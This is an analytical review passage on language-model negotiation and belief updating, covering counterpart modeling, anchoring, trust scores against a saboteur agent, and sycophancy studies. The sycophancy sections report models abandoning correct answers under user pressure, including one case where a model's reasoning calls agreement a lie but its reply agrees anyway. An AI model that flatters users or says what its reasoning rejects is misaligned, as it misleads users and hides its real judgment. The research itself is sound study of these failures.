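Besides deciding whether to trust a counterpart, a negotiator has to work out what the counterpart wants most and the worst deal it would accept. Counterparts usually keep both private and may lie about them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that a negotiator can read the other side correctly and still get a poor deal.

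### Knowing what the buyer wants

In the experiment, two copies of a language model negotiate a car sale with ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The researchers randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. They scored the final deal for each side on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal.

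A good negotiator concedes terms that matter more to the other side and asks for something in return. If the buyer badly wants a luxury interior and the seller hardly minds, the seller should offer it in exchange for a higher price. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether models do this by giving a ranked list of the other side's preferences to the buyer, the seller, both or neither. They told informed agents to use the list as leverage. They mainly used Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, from the same year.

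To score beliefs, another language model read each agent's written reasoning and recorded what the agent said the other side wanted, such as a lower price. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the direction the other side wanted it to move. Informed agents' accuracy passed roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, although it rose more slowly for sellers than for buyers.

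This figure is weak evidence of how well the agents update, because informed agents could read the answers in their instructions. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, but they could give some of their answers without evidence, since every buyer wants a lower price. The experiment is more useful as a test of what agents do with a correct belief.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
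|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, since each condition had only 100 negotiations, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The result was similar with DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

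The buyer's gain may also be smaller than it looks. These averages may leave out failed negotiations, as those in the paper's second experiment do. If so, counting each failure as 0 would give the buyer an average of about 0.56 whether or not the seller had the list. The seller's score would drop from 0.39 to 0.31.

The information didn't help sellers because they tended to move toward what they believed the buyer wanted without gaining on their own priorities. They seem to have used the list of the buyer's preferences to choose what to concede. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Yet the average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

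The instructions may partly explain this, because they also told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was preferable to no deal. An agent that took these instructions seriously would concede a lot, whatever it knew about the other side.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct the problem by making both agents write down what to give, what to ask for and the combined package before each offer. With informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each offer made sense alone, but together they brought the agents no closer to a deal. As in the matrix games, the agents were better at judging the other side than at choosing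 their own moves.

### The pull of the first offer

In the 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price that either side proposed and had little to do with how much the buyer or seller cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, but a first offer can pull the deal toward itself and can also shift the other side's belief about the offerer's limit.

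A seller's opening price can change the final price without changing the buyer's beliefs. Suppose a buyer always offers $400 and then agrees to meet the seller halfway. An opening price of $550 leads to a deal at $475, and one of $520 leads to a deal at $460, even if the buyer never considers the lowest price the seller would take. The car data show only that final prices tracked first offers. The researchers scored beliefs about which terms mattered to the other side, not about the lowest price a seller would take.

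An agent may also be right to move its belief toward the first offer, because the offer can be evidence. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be $400 or $480, so the buyer's average estimate is $440. Sellers with the $480 minimum tend to open higher, as the table shows.

| Opening price | How often with a $400 limit | How often with a $480 limit | Correct chance that the limit is $480 | Expected limit |
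|---|---|---|---|---|
| $550 | 80% | 40% | 33% | $427 |
| $600 | 20% | 60% | 75% | $460 |

After an opening price of $600, a buyer who still expects a limit of $440 has under-updated, and one who is sure that the limit is $480 has over-updated. Even a buyer who follows Bayes' rule will aim for a higher price after a higher opening. If this buyer would pay up to $540 and aims for the midpoint between that and the limit it expects the seller to have, its target is $483 after the lower opening and $500 after the higher one. The increase is a third of the difference between the two openings.

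If every seller opens at $600 as a tactic, the offer gives no evidence about a particular seller's limit. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a buyer who knows about the tactic should still expect a limit of $440.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation with four models from 2024. They told the seller to open above its target price, and in one condition they warned the buyer about this. Without the warning, the tactic raised the final price by 26% to 44% of the gap between the two sides' target prices, depending on the model. The warning undid only 16% of this effect for GPT-4o and 49% for Qwen2.5, with GPT-4 and Llama 3 in between.

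The warned buyers had less reason to treat a high opening as evidence, so the remaining effect looks more like an error. But the researchers measured prices, and a buyer that didn't treat the opening as evidence could still have paid more by meeting the seller halfway. High openings had less effect on buyers using the reasoning models o1 and QwQ. Their reasoning might have helped them estimate the seller's limit better or just made them bargain harder.

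Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, varied the opening price directly. In a negotiation over a camera from their benchmark, AgoraBench, they set the seller's opening price at $550 or $520, and in another version they had the buyer make the first offer. The table gives the average final price for three older Gemini models acting as the buyer.

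| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer offers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $5 to $15, or 18% to 49% of the change. The buyer in the worked example moved by 33%, so the size of this effect alone doesn't prove that the models made a mistake. The researchers had chosen the opening prices themselves, so the prices gave no information about the seller's costs, but the buyers couldn't have known that. Making the first offer helped two of the buyers but not Gemini 1.5 Flash.

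To test whether a belief is anchored, an experimenter would have to ask the buyer to estimate the seller's limit before and after the first offer, and tell the buyer how sellers choose their opening offers. If the buyer knew that a coin toss had decided between opening offers of $520 and $550, any difference in its estimates would be an error.

GPT-4o-mini made a more obvious mistake as the buyer in one AgoraBench negotiation. It offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then went back to $480 and made a deal. A buyer can have good reason to lower an offer, such as learning about a defect, but here the seller could tell from the reversals that the buyer's stated limits meant little. Oh and colleagues say that smaller models are especially prone to such reversals, but a single dialogue does not show how often they happen.

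The correction is to ask the buyer to estimate the seller's cost and then work out how good each possible price would be. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, inferred from the size of a concession that the seller's cost was probably close to $400. Newer models also benefited. GPT-5.1's average score on single products, out of a maximum of 3, rose from 1.85 to 2.03, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 1.46 to 1.78.

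These gains don't show that the buyers' beliefs became more accurate. The prompt told them to assume the lowest realistic cost, which encourages a biased estimate that may still be useful for bargaining. It also gave them the formula that the researchers used to score the deals, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what to aim for.

### Bargaining against a Bayesian standard

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2025) compared people and language models with a program that applies Bayes' rule. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a trade and the other two accept or decline, with the players taking turns as proposer.

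The Bayesian program keeps a list of the values that each opponent might place on a chip. It assumes that opponents accept any trade that benefits them immediately and decline all others. Suppose it offers three green chips for two red ones. The green chips are worth $1.50 in total, so an opponent should accept only if a red chip is worth less than $0.75 to them. If an opponent accepts, the program discards all higher values, and its average estimate for that opponent falls from $0.55 to about $0.43. If both opponents decline, it discards the lower values for both, and its estimates rise to about $0.88.

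In the simplest version of the game, groups of Bayesian programs achieved 74% of the greatest possible gain from trade. They earned more than the other groups in every version. GPT-4o did about as well as the 216 human participants, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and were seldom refused. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they offered and were often refused. The language models may have offered so much because they misjudged what others would accept or because they were generally ready to compromise. The study did not record the models' beliefs, so it can't separate these explanations.

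The program, like the Bayesian Assistant in the flight task, would be a less reliable standard in games with people, who might turn down a profitable trade in the hope of a better offer. Qian and colleagues had each type of player compete only against its own type, so the program never played an opponent that violated its assumption.

*Belief Calibration Under ToM Elicitation*, a web page accompanying a paper on another trading game, reports how accurately models estimated the value their opponents placed on each item. The models gave estimates on every turn, and the researchers compared them with the opponents' own reports. GPT-4o's estimates were much less accurate than those of o3 and GPT-5. The stronger models' estimates often improved during the game, which suggests that they learned from the trades. Each model played against a copy of itself, so it could have started with a good guess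 by assuming that its opponent shared its values, but that wouldn't explain the later improvement.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied newer models in 9,840 negotiations between supply-chain agents. The buyer knows the demand for a product, and the seller has to infer it from the buyer's behavior. Liang and Xu compared nine models, including GPT-5.2, with an equilibrium in which both sides bargain optimally and update by Bayes' rule. The models took 2.98 rounds on average to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

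The study did not measure sellers' beliefs, so the delay is not direct evidence that they learned too little from each offer, and other results point away from this explanation. The most capable models took longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and captured more of the available value before losses from delay were deducted. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. An agent may therefore agree quickly because it failed to check the deal rather than because it learned quickly about the other side.

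### Trust scores that did not produce agreement

A negotiator that meets the same parties repeatedly can also learn who is bargaining in good faith. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether this knowledge helps. Five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects, each with five issues and four options per issue. They take turns proposing a complete deal, which passes if at least four of the five support it, including the proposer. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. Each project has at least seven possible deals that all four honest agents should prefer to no deal.

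Unlike the escape-room agents, which revealed their trust by paying for checks, these agents report it as a number from 0 to 1. Everyone starts at 0.5. After each game, an agent scores the others' behavior and updates its trust with a moving average:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × score for the latest game

The decay setting, λ, determines how much of the old trust remains after each game. The researchers set it to 0.7, so the latest game supplied 30% of the new value. If an agent with a trust of 0.8 starts to obstruct and scores 0.2 in every game, its trust falls to 0.62 after the first of those games.

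| Decay setting | Trust after one bad game | After three | After five | Bad games before trust falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 7 |

With a low setting, trust scores respond quickly when an agent's behavior changes, but they also move too much after one unlucky game. The saboteur in this experiment never changed, which favors a high setting. When Sarker and colleagues recalculated the trust scores from the same assessments, the saboteur had the lowest score 85.0% of the time with a setting of 0.5, 88.0% with 0.7 and 92.2% with 0.9. But the average gap between trust in honest agents and trust in the saboteur shrank from 0.33 to 0.21, because the slower scores stayed closer to their starting values.

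A moving average also gives every game the same weight, so a deal reached in the first round counts as much as 15 rounds of obstruction, even though the longer game may contain far more evidence. The researchers also tried having the model count good and bad acts and a program calculate trust from the totals, with older evidence gradually fading. This method reliably detected the saboteur in every condition of the main experiments, but it too gave the same total weight to each game with any evidence.

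The agents could disagree about what trust meant. When Grok 4.1 Fast agents chose their own criteria and received advice on using trust, those instructed to bargain hard gave the saboteur an average trust of 0.56, while more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often treated constant refusal as a sign of reliability, while the others saw it as unwillingness to cooperate. Both groups could have predicted the saboteur's next vote equally well, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that either group updated incorrectly.

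But the honest agents usually identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game of the main experiment, the saboteur had the lowest trust in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The table shows how often Grok's games ended in agreement in a second experiment, which had one hard bargainer and three flexible agents. The ranges cover the three ways of calculating trust.

| What the honest agents received | Games ending in agreement |
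|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own trust scores | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| Random scores and advice on using them | 55.5% |
| Their own trust scores and the same advice | 58.0% to 68.5% |

The improvement came mainly from using trust differently, not from judging the others better. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents the advice along with trust scores that had been formed without it, agreement reached 61.5% to 66.0%. They use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the agreement that agents lose by using their trust poorly.

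Gemini 2.5 Flash's trust scores were more accurate, but it benefited less from them. When it chose its own criteria in the main experiment, it gave the saboteur the lowest score about 98% of the time. It reached agreement in 47.0% of games with those scores, the same rate as without them, and the advice did not help.

Because of the voting rule, agents could know whom to distrust and still fail to agree. A deal can survive one rejection but not two, so if the saboteur always rejects, any honest agent other than the proposer can block the deal. In most failed games, a hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that would have satisfied all the honest agents. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it rarely noted in its reasoning (0.8% of cases) that this made its own vote decisive.

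Rejecting such a deal is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the deal is worth 77 points to the hard bargainer, ending without a deal is worth 67, and a deal worth 92 might still be possible. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the better deal exceeds 40%. An agent that forgets about the saboteur's vote will overestimate that chance, so distrust is useful here only if it changes the agent's prediction of what will pass.

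The researchers also instructed hard bargainers to reject deals that were only slightly better than no deal and to ignore time pressure, which caused some of these failures. Without trust scores, two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, reached agreement in about 95% of games, so the researchers concentrated on Grok and Gemini, which had more room for improvement.

### Estimating preferences from offers and words

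Another correction has the language model interpret messages while a program keeps track of what each party wants. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 in a six-party negotiation over a sports park. The parties must settle five issues, including environmental protection, jobs and compensation for nearby cities. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals are acceptable to all six.

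The program starts with a list of candidate preferences, each combining one of 120 possible rankings of the issues with one of 720 patterns of preferred options. It then uses two kinds of evidence to update each candidate's probability.

The first is the party's offers. The program assumes that a party starts by asking for deals it values highly and gradually accepts less. An offer is therefore likely under a candidate if its value under that candidate is close to the level expected for the round.

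The second is what the party says. The language model turns each message into simple statements, such as "prefers issue E". The likelihood of a party saying that an issue matters is the issue's share of the total weight under that candidate. The program combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplication:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of the offer × likelihood of the words

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The program divides the results by their sum to turn them into probabilities.

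Suppose there are only two candidates, both equally likely. Compensation has half the total weight under the first and a fifth under the second. If the party says compensation is important, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first candidate is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If its offer is also twice as likely under the first candidate, the combined ratio is 5, and the probability of that candidate rises from 50% to 83%.

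This calculation treats the words and the offer as separate evidence. But parties often use words to explain their offers, and then the program counts some of the evidence twice. If the words added no information beyond the offer, the correct probability would be only 67%. The instructions for reading messages could cause further over-updating, because they require the language model to find at least one preference for every party, even one that has said nothing informative.

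The researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method. The table gives the results when every party used the method. The estimation error is the average squared difference between the leading party's estimates and the others' true scores for each option. Partial agreement means at least five parties, including the two with a veto, found the final deal acceptable.

| Method | All six agreed | At least partial agreement | Estimation error |
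|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 37% | 76% | not measured |
| GPT-4.1 estimates preferences directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayesian program, offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayesian program, offers and words | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Most of the gain in full agreement came from tracking offers. Adding words raised full agreement by another 6 percentage points but slightly reduced partial agreement. With words added, the error for the environmental group fell from 324 to 201, but the error for the mayor rose from 112 to 159.

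GPT-4.1's direct estimates were almost as accurate on average as those of the full Bayesian method, yet they led to about half as many full agreements. The Bayesian method may have helped by keeping its estimates consistent from round to round, or its errors may have mattered less for finding a deal. Even with ordinary prompting, the parties proposed at least one deal that met the standard for partial agreement in 97% of negotiations, but the final deal met that standard in only 76%. Many failures therefore happened because the parties didn't return to a good deal they had already proposed.

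The method also assumes that parties are broadly truthful about what they want, which is risky in a negotiation. Suppose a party speaks truthfully half the time and otherwise names one of the five issues at random. Its statement about compensation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 instead of 2.5, so the probability of the first candidate should rise to 78% instead of 83%. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a measure of reliability that would give a party's words less weight when they conflict with its offers.

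## Giving way to advice and repeated pressure

It is easier to measure how much weight a counterpart's words deserve when they are about a fact. In most of the experiments below, a model answers a question, and then an adviser or a user disagrees. The question may be about a city's latitude or a logic puzzle, for example, but the right response to the disagreement depends on how reliable the counterpart is. Disagreement is strong evidence if the counterpart is usually right and no evidence if they are guessing. The size of the model's update therefore shows how much weight it gives the counterpart, even if nobody asks what it thinks of them.

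### An adviser who is right 70% of the time

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Gemma first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it an answer supposedly from another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

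The researchers also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Replacing it left Gemma with no record of the answer, because a model works only from the text it is given. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy.

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its first answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. The adviser would do this 30% of the time if Gemma were right and 70% of the time if Gemma were wrong. The new odds are

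4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.71

which is a probability of 63%. Gemma should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser agrees instead, confidence should rise to 90%. With two options, a Bayesian changes its answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

### Stubbornness and collapse in the same model

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. The table breaks this down by type of advice. The middle column gives the gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the Bayesian reference, in percentage points. (The 12% in the first row follows from the other figures.)

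| Advice and first answer | Confidence compared with the Bayesian reference | Changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None, answer hidden | 0 | about 12% |
| None, answer visible | +21 | 0% |
| Agrees, answer hidden | +5 | near 0% |
| Agrees, answer visible | +9 | 0% |
| Disagrees, answer hidden | −30 | 85.0% |
| Disagrees, answer visible | +9 | 39.2% |

The second row shows what Kumaran and colleagues call a choice-supportive bias. Gemma learned nothing new, but seeing its own answer made it far too confident. Gemma made the opposite error in the fifth row, where its first answer was hidden. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the correct size would take Gemma from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers.

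With its answer hidden, Gemma was as likely as not to give way to a 70% accurate adviser even when it had been 96% confident. The same was true at 92% confidence for a 60% accurate adviser and at 77% for a 50% accurate one. On a two-option question, a 50% accurate adviser is no better than a coin toss, but Gemma treated it as if it were right 77% of the time.

In the last row, which most resembles an ordinary conversation, the two biases nearly cancel, and Gemma updates slightly too little. Small changes in the situation could make it update too much or too little. Suppose a model starts out 75% confident in its answer, and seeing that answer multiplies its odds by 4, but only once. Several independent advisers, each 60% accurate, then disagree one after another. Each disagreement should divide the odds by 1.5, but the model divides them by 4.

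| Stage | Bayes' rule | Model with both biases |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 75% | 92% |
| After one adviser disagrees | 67% | 75% |
| After two | 57% | 43% |
| After three | 47% | 16% |

This model is overconfident after one objection and underconfident after two. The numbers are invented, and Kumaran and colleagues gave only one piece of advice per question, so how the biases add up over a longer exchange is a guess. But the example shows how one model could prompt both complaints that users make, that it won't listen and that it gives in too easily.

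The researchers tested several explanations for the choice-supportive bias and found that it depended on whose answer Gemma was shown. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model, Gemma changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, so the bias disappeared. Gemma was not just copying the visible answer, because on a very easy task it usually corrected a planted wrong answer. It also was not simply favoring text in its context over knowledge from training, because the bias was as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

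A model sometimes has good reason to trust its own earlier answer. If it has spent an hour on a problem and can now see only its conclusion, that conclusion is good evidence. Here, the first answer was a single letter that Gemma produced from knowledge it still had, so Gemma had no reason to give it extra weight.

GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, though the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. In the 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors report that the biases hold across diverse models and extend from factual questions to reasoning tasks. The models named in the preprint are all from 2024 and early 2025.

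### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

Real users can object more than once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who is sure of something false and never concedes. On each turn, Claude reads the tested model's last reply and writes a new one-sentence challenge, choosing from 24 tactics such as appeals to popularity or pity. The conversation ends after 25 turns or when the tested model collapses, meaning that it asserts the false claim as a general truth.

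Half of the 200 opening questions rest on a factual mistake, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The other half ask for advice based on a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations that had collapsed by each turn.

| Model | Facts, turn 5 | Facts, turn 10 | Facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
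| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The collapses in the table include the 2% to 8% of factual conversations, depending on the model, in which the first reply did not give the correct answer. Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.

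These rates are bad, because repeated objections from a person who never concedes are hardly evidence. The user does make a new argument each time, but most of these arguments are fallacies.

The table does not show that models become more likely to give way as pressure continues, however, because it gives running totals of collapses, which cannot fall. Among the conversations in which GPT-5.6 Terra still held its factual position after turn 5, 27% collapsed in the next five turns. In each later block of five turns, 11% to 17% of the remaining conversations collapsed. The rate may have been lower in later turns because the remaining conversations were about questions on which the model was surer.

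### Claims that are hard to check

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model yield to a user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The researchers asked eight recent models, with reasoning switched off, the same 200 questions. In each four-turn conversation, the model answered and the user then pushed one particular answer three times. When a question had a correct answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The researchers counted how often the model endorsed the pushed answer at the end, excluding cases where it had endorsed that answer from the start.

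| Type of question | Conversations in which the model yielded |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Puzzles where at least four clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Removing question type from a statistical model of which language models yield, and when, reduced the explained variation by 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the identity of the language model reduced it by 0.139, and removing the style of pressure reduced it by 0.009. The first figure partly depends on which questions were included. Endorsing a user's personal choice is often not an error, and a benchmark without questions about personal choices would show a smaller gap between question types.

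The puzzles give cleaner evidence because the researchers built the questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair use the same puzzle and clues, but the user pushes a different wrong answer in each. One answer can be ruled out with a single clue, while the other takes several. All eight models gave in more often when ruling out the user's answer took several clues. When it took 12 or 16, they gave in 48.0% of the time.

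Most of the yielding occurred on puzzles the models could not reliably solve. Yang and colleagues judged whether a model could solve a puzzle from its first answers in the other 12 versions of the conversation. On the harder puzzles, models yielded in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not reliably solve, compared with 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. With reasoning set to maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of the harder puzzles and never yielded on any of them.

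A model that can't solve a puzzle may be right to defer to the user. If it is guessing among five options, any user who is right more than a fifth of the time is worth following. The users in this experiment were always wrong, but the models had no way to detect this.

Guo and colleagues used another method to separate doubt from deference. They measured a model's uncertainty about a question by asking it up to 100 times and looking at how much its answers varied. They then offered the model an additional wrong option and let it change its answer. GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5% of the economics questions it had always answered the same way and on 21.9% of those where its answers had varied. On business questions the figures were 13.9% and 29.9%, but on medical diagnosis they were nearly equal, at 16.6% and 18.1%.

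The study calls switching from a perfectly consistent answer "pure sycophancy", which seems too strong. A model can be consistently wrong, particularly on hard medical questions, and so have good reason to reconsider. In the main experiment, the model was only asked to consider an alternative and was not told that the alternative was right, so it had no stated opinion to go along with.

### The objection and the proposed answer

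A user who says "No, it's Lisbon" both objects to the model's answer and proposes another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used short trivia questions to separate the effects of objecting and proposing an answer. Qwen2.5-7B got 119 of 200 questions right on its first try. The table shows what happened to its right and wrong answers after different follow-up messages.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
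|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is right | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the losses after a correct answer are scoring errors.)

Qwen and other small models almost never corrected a wrong answer unless someone supplied the answer. This fits Tran's conclusion that the proposed answer changes the model's response and the objection does not. The conclusion fits less well when the model starts with the right answer. Qwen abandoned 71 right answers after being told only "I think that's wrong", almost as many as when it was given a wrong answer without an objection. Adding an objection to a wrong answer made it less persuasive, and the study doesn't settle why.

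It is usually a mistake for a model to drop its answer when someone only says it is wrong, even if that person is fairly reliable. Suppose a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and four alternatives 10% each, and the objection is three times as likely if the answer is wrong. The probability of the first answer falls to 33%, but each alternative rises only to 17%. The model should still give its first answer, but with less confidence.

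Qwen also adopted bare answers at nearly the same rate whether they were true (70%) or false (65%). The two rates come from different questions, since the true answers were given on questions Qwen had got wrong, but it plainly did little to check the answers.

When there are only two options, objecting to one implies that the other is right. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts, and asserting the opposite verdict changed 15% to 34%. The models gave up a correct verdict in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points, but these rates imply a drop of about 13.

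### Flattery or reasonable doubt

These studies disagree about why models yield. Tang and colleagues think the models are choosing to please. They examined the models' written reasoning at the moment of collapse, where it was visible. On factual questions, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of collapses for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

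That example is hard to read as honest doubt. The percentages are weaker evidence against it, because a model that has come to doubt the correct position can still write it down.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models don't give the user's claims special weight. They gave exam questions to two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet), attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. The models followed experts and reference works more often than users, and followed any source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When a user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. An agent that weighs evidence would behave this way, although the study doesn't calculate how much the models should have updated.

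The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases. If the models were agreeing only to please the user, they should have stopped when the user wouldn't see the answer. But training could have left them with a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees it. The researchers also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness counted, which may have suppressed flattery throughout. However, an unsupported claim was more persuasive when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

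Kumaran and colleagues raise a different objection to the flattery explanation. A model that was flattering the user should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement, but Gemma overreacted only to disagreement. Flattery also would not make a model less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer, as Gemma was.

The accounts conflict partly because the studies examined different situations. Shapira and colleagues studied a single claim about a multiple-choice question, where doubt is a natural response. Tang and colleagues studied long arguments with a user who may sound hurt. Models hardly ever gave up established facts in Yang and colleagues' scripted conversations, while *SPINE*'s adaptive user got models to abandon a quarter to a half of factual positions within five turns. When Tang and colleagues replaced that user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek's collapse rate by turn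 5 fell from 50% to 20%. So doubt and a wish to end the argument probably both contribute, with doubt explaining more of the yielding on hard questions and the wish to end the argument explaining more of it on easy ones. Asking for the model's probability in a separate, private request after each collapse would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The studies also disagree about emotional appeals. In *SPINE*, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal and on 21.6% of turns with plain pushback. Yang and colleagues found that emotional wording was slightly less effective than plain repetition. Their result is better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned the wording in advance, whereas the simulated user in *SPINE* chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. However, the emotional wording Yang and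 colleagues used was a scripted opening line, which is a poor imitation of how an upset person talks.

Social pressure can reduce the error in a model's beliefs without improving its judgment. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probabilities to a Bayesian reference, both with and without a user who favors one answer. The user's opinion increased the error when a model had already moved too far toward the favored answer, but nearly always reduced it when the model had moved too little, by pushing the model closer to that answer. A researcher who measured only the total error could mistake this reduction for good judgment.

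### Debaters who both expect to win

Models make the opposite mistake in debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debate policy motions. Each debater gave three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. This estimate is a direct judgment of the opponent, since winning depends on who argues better. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%.

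| Opponent | After the opening speech | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, after being told the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their own chance of winning at 75% or more. People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

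The rise is partly excusable because a debater stated its chances after writing its own speech but before reading the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side. But it should have expected a reply of similar quality, especially when debating a copy of itself.

A model that gives way when a user objects can grow more confident when a debate opponent does. One reason may be that the rules require the opponent to disagree, so only the quality of the opponent's arguments carries information. The debaters could rightly ignore the fact of disagreement and still overrate their own side. A choice-supportive bias would have that effect, since each debater's own speeches accumulate in its context. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test debaters with their speeches hidden or attributed to someone else. Telling a model to win may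 also be enough to make it sound confident.

### Correcting one bias without feeding the other

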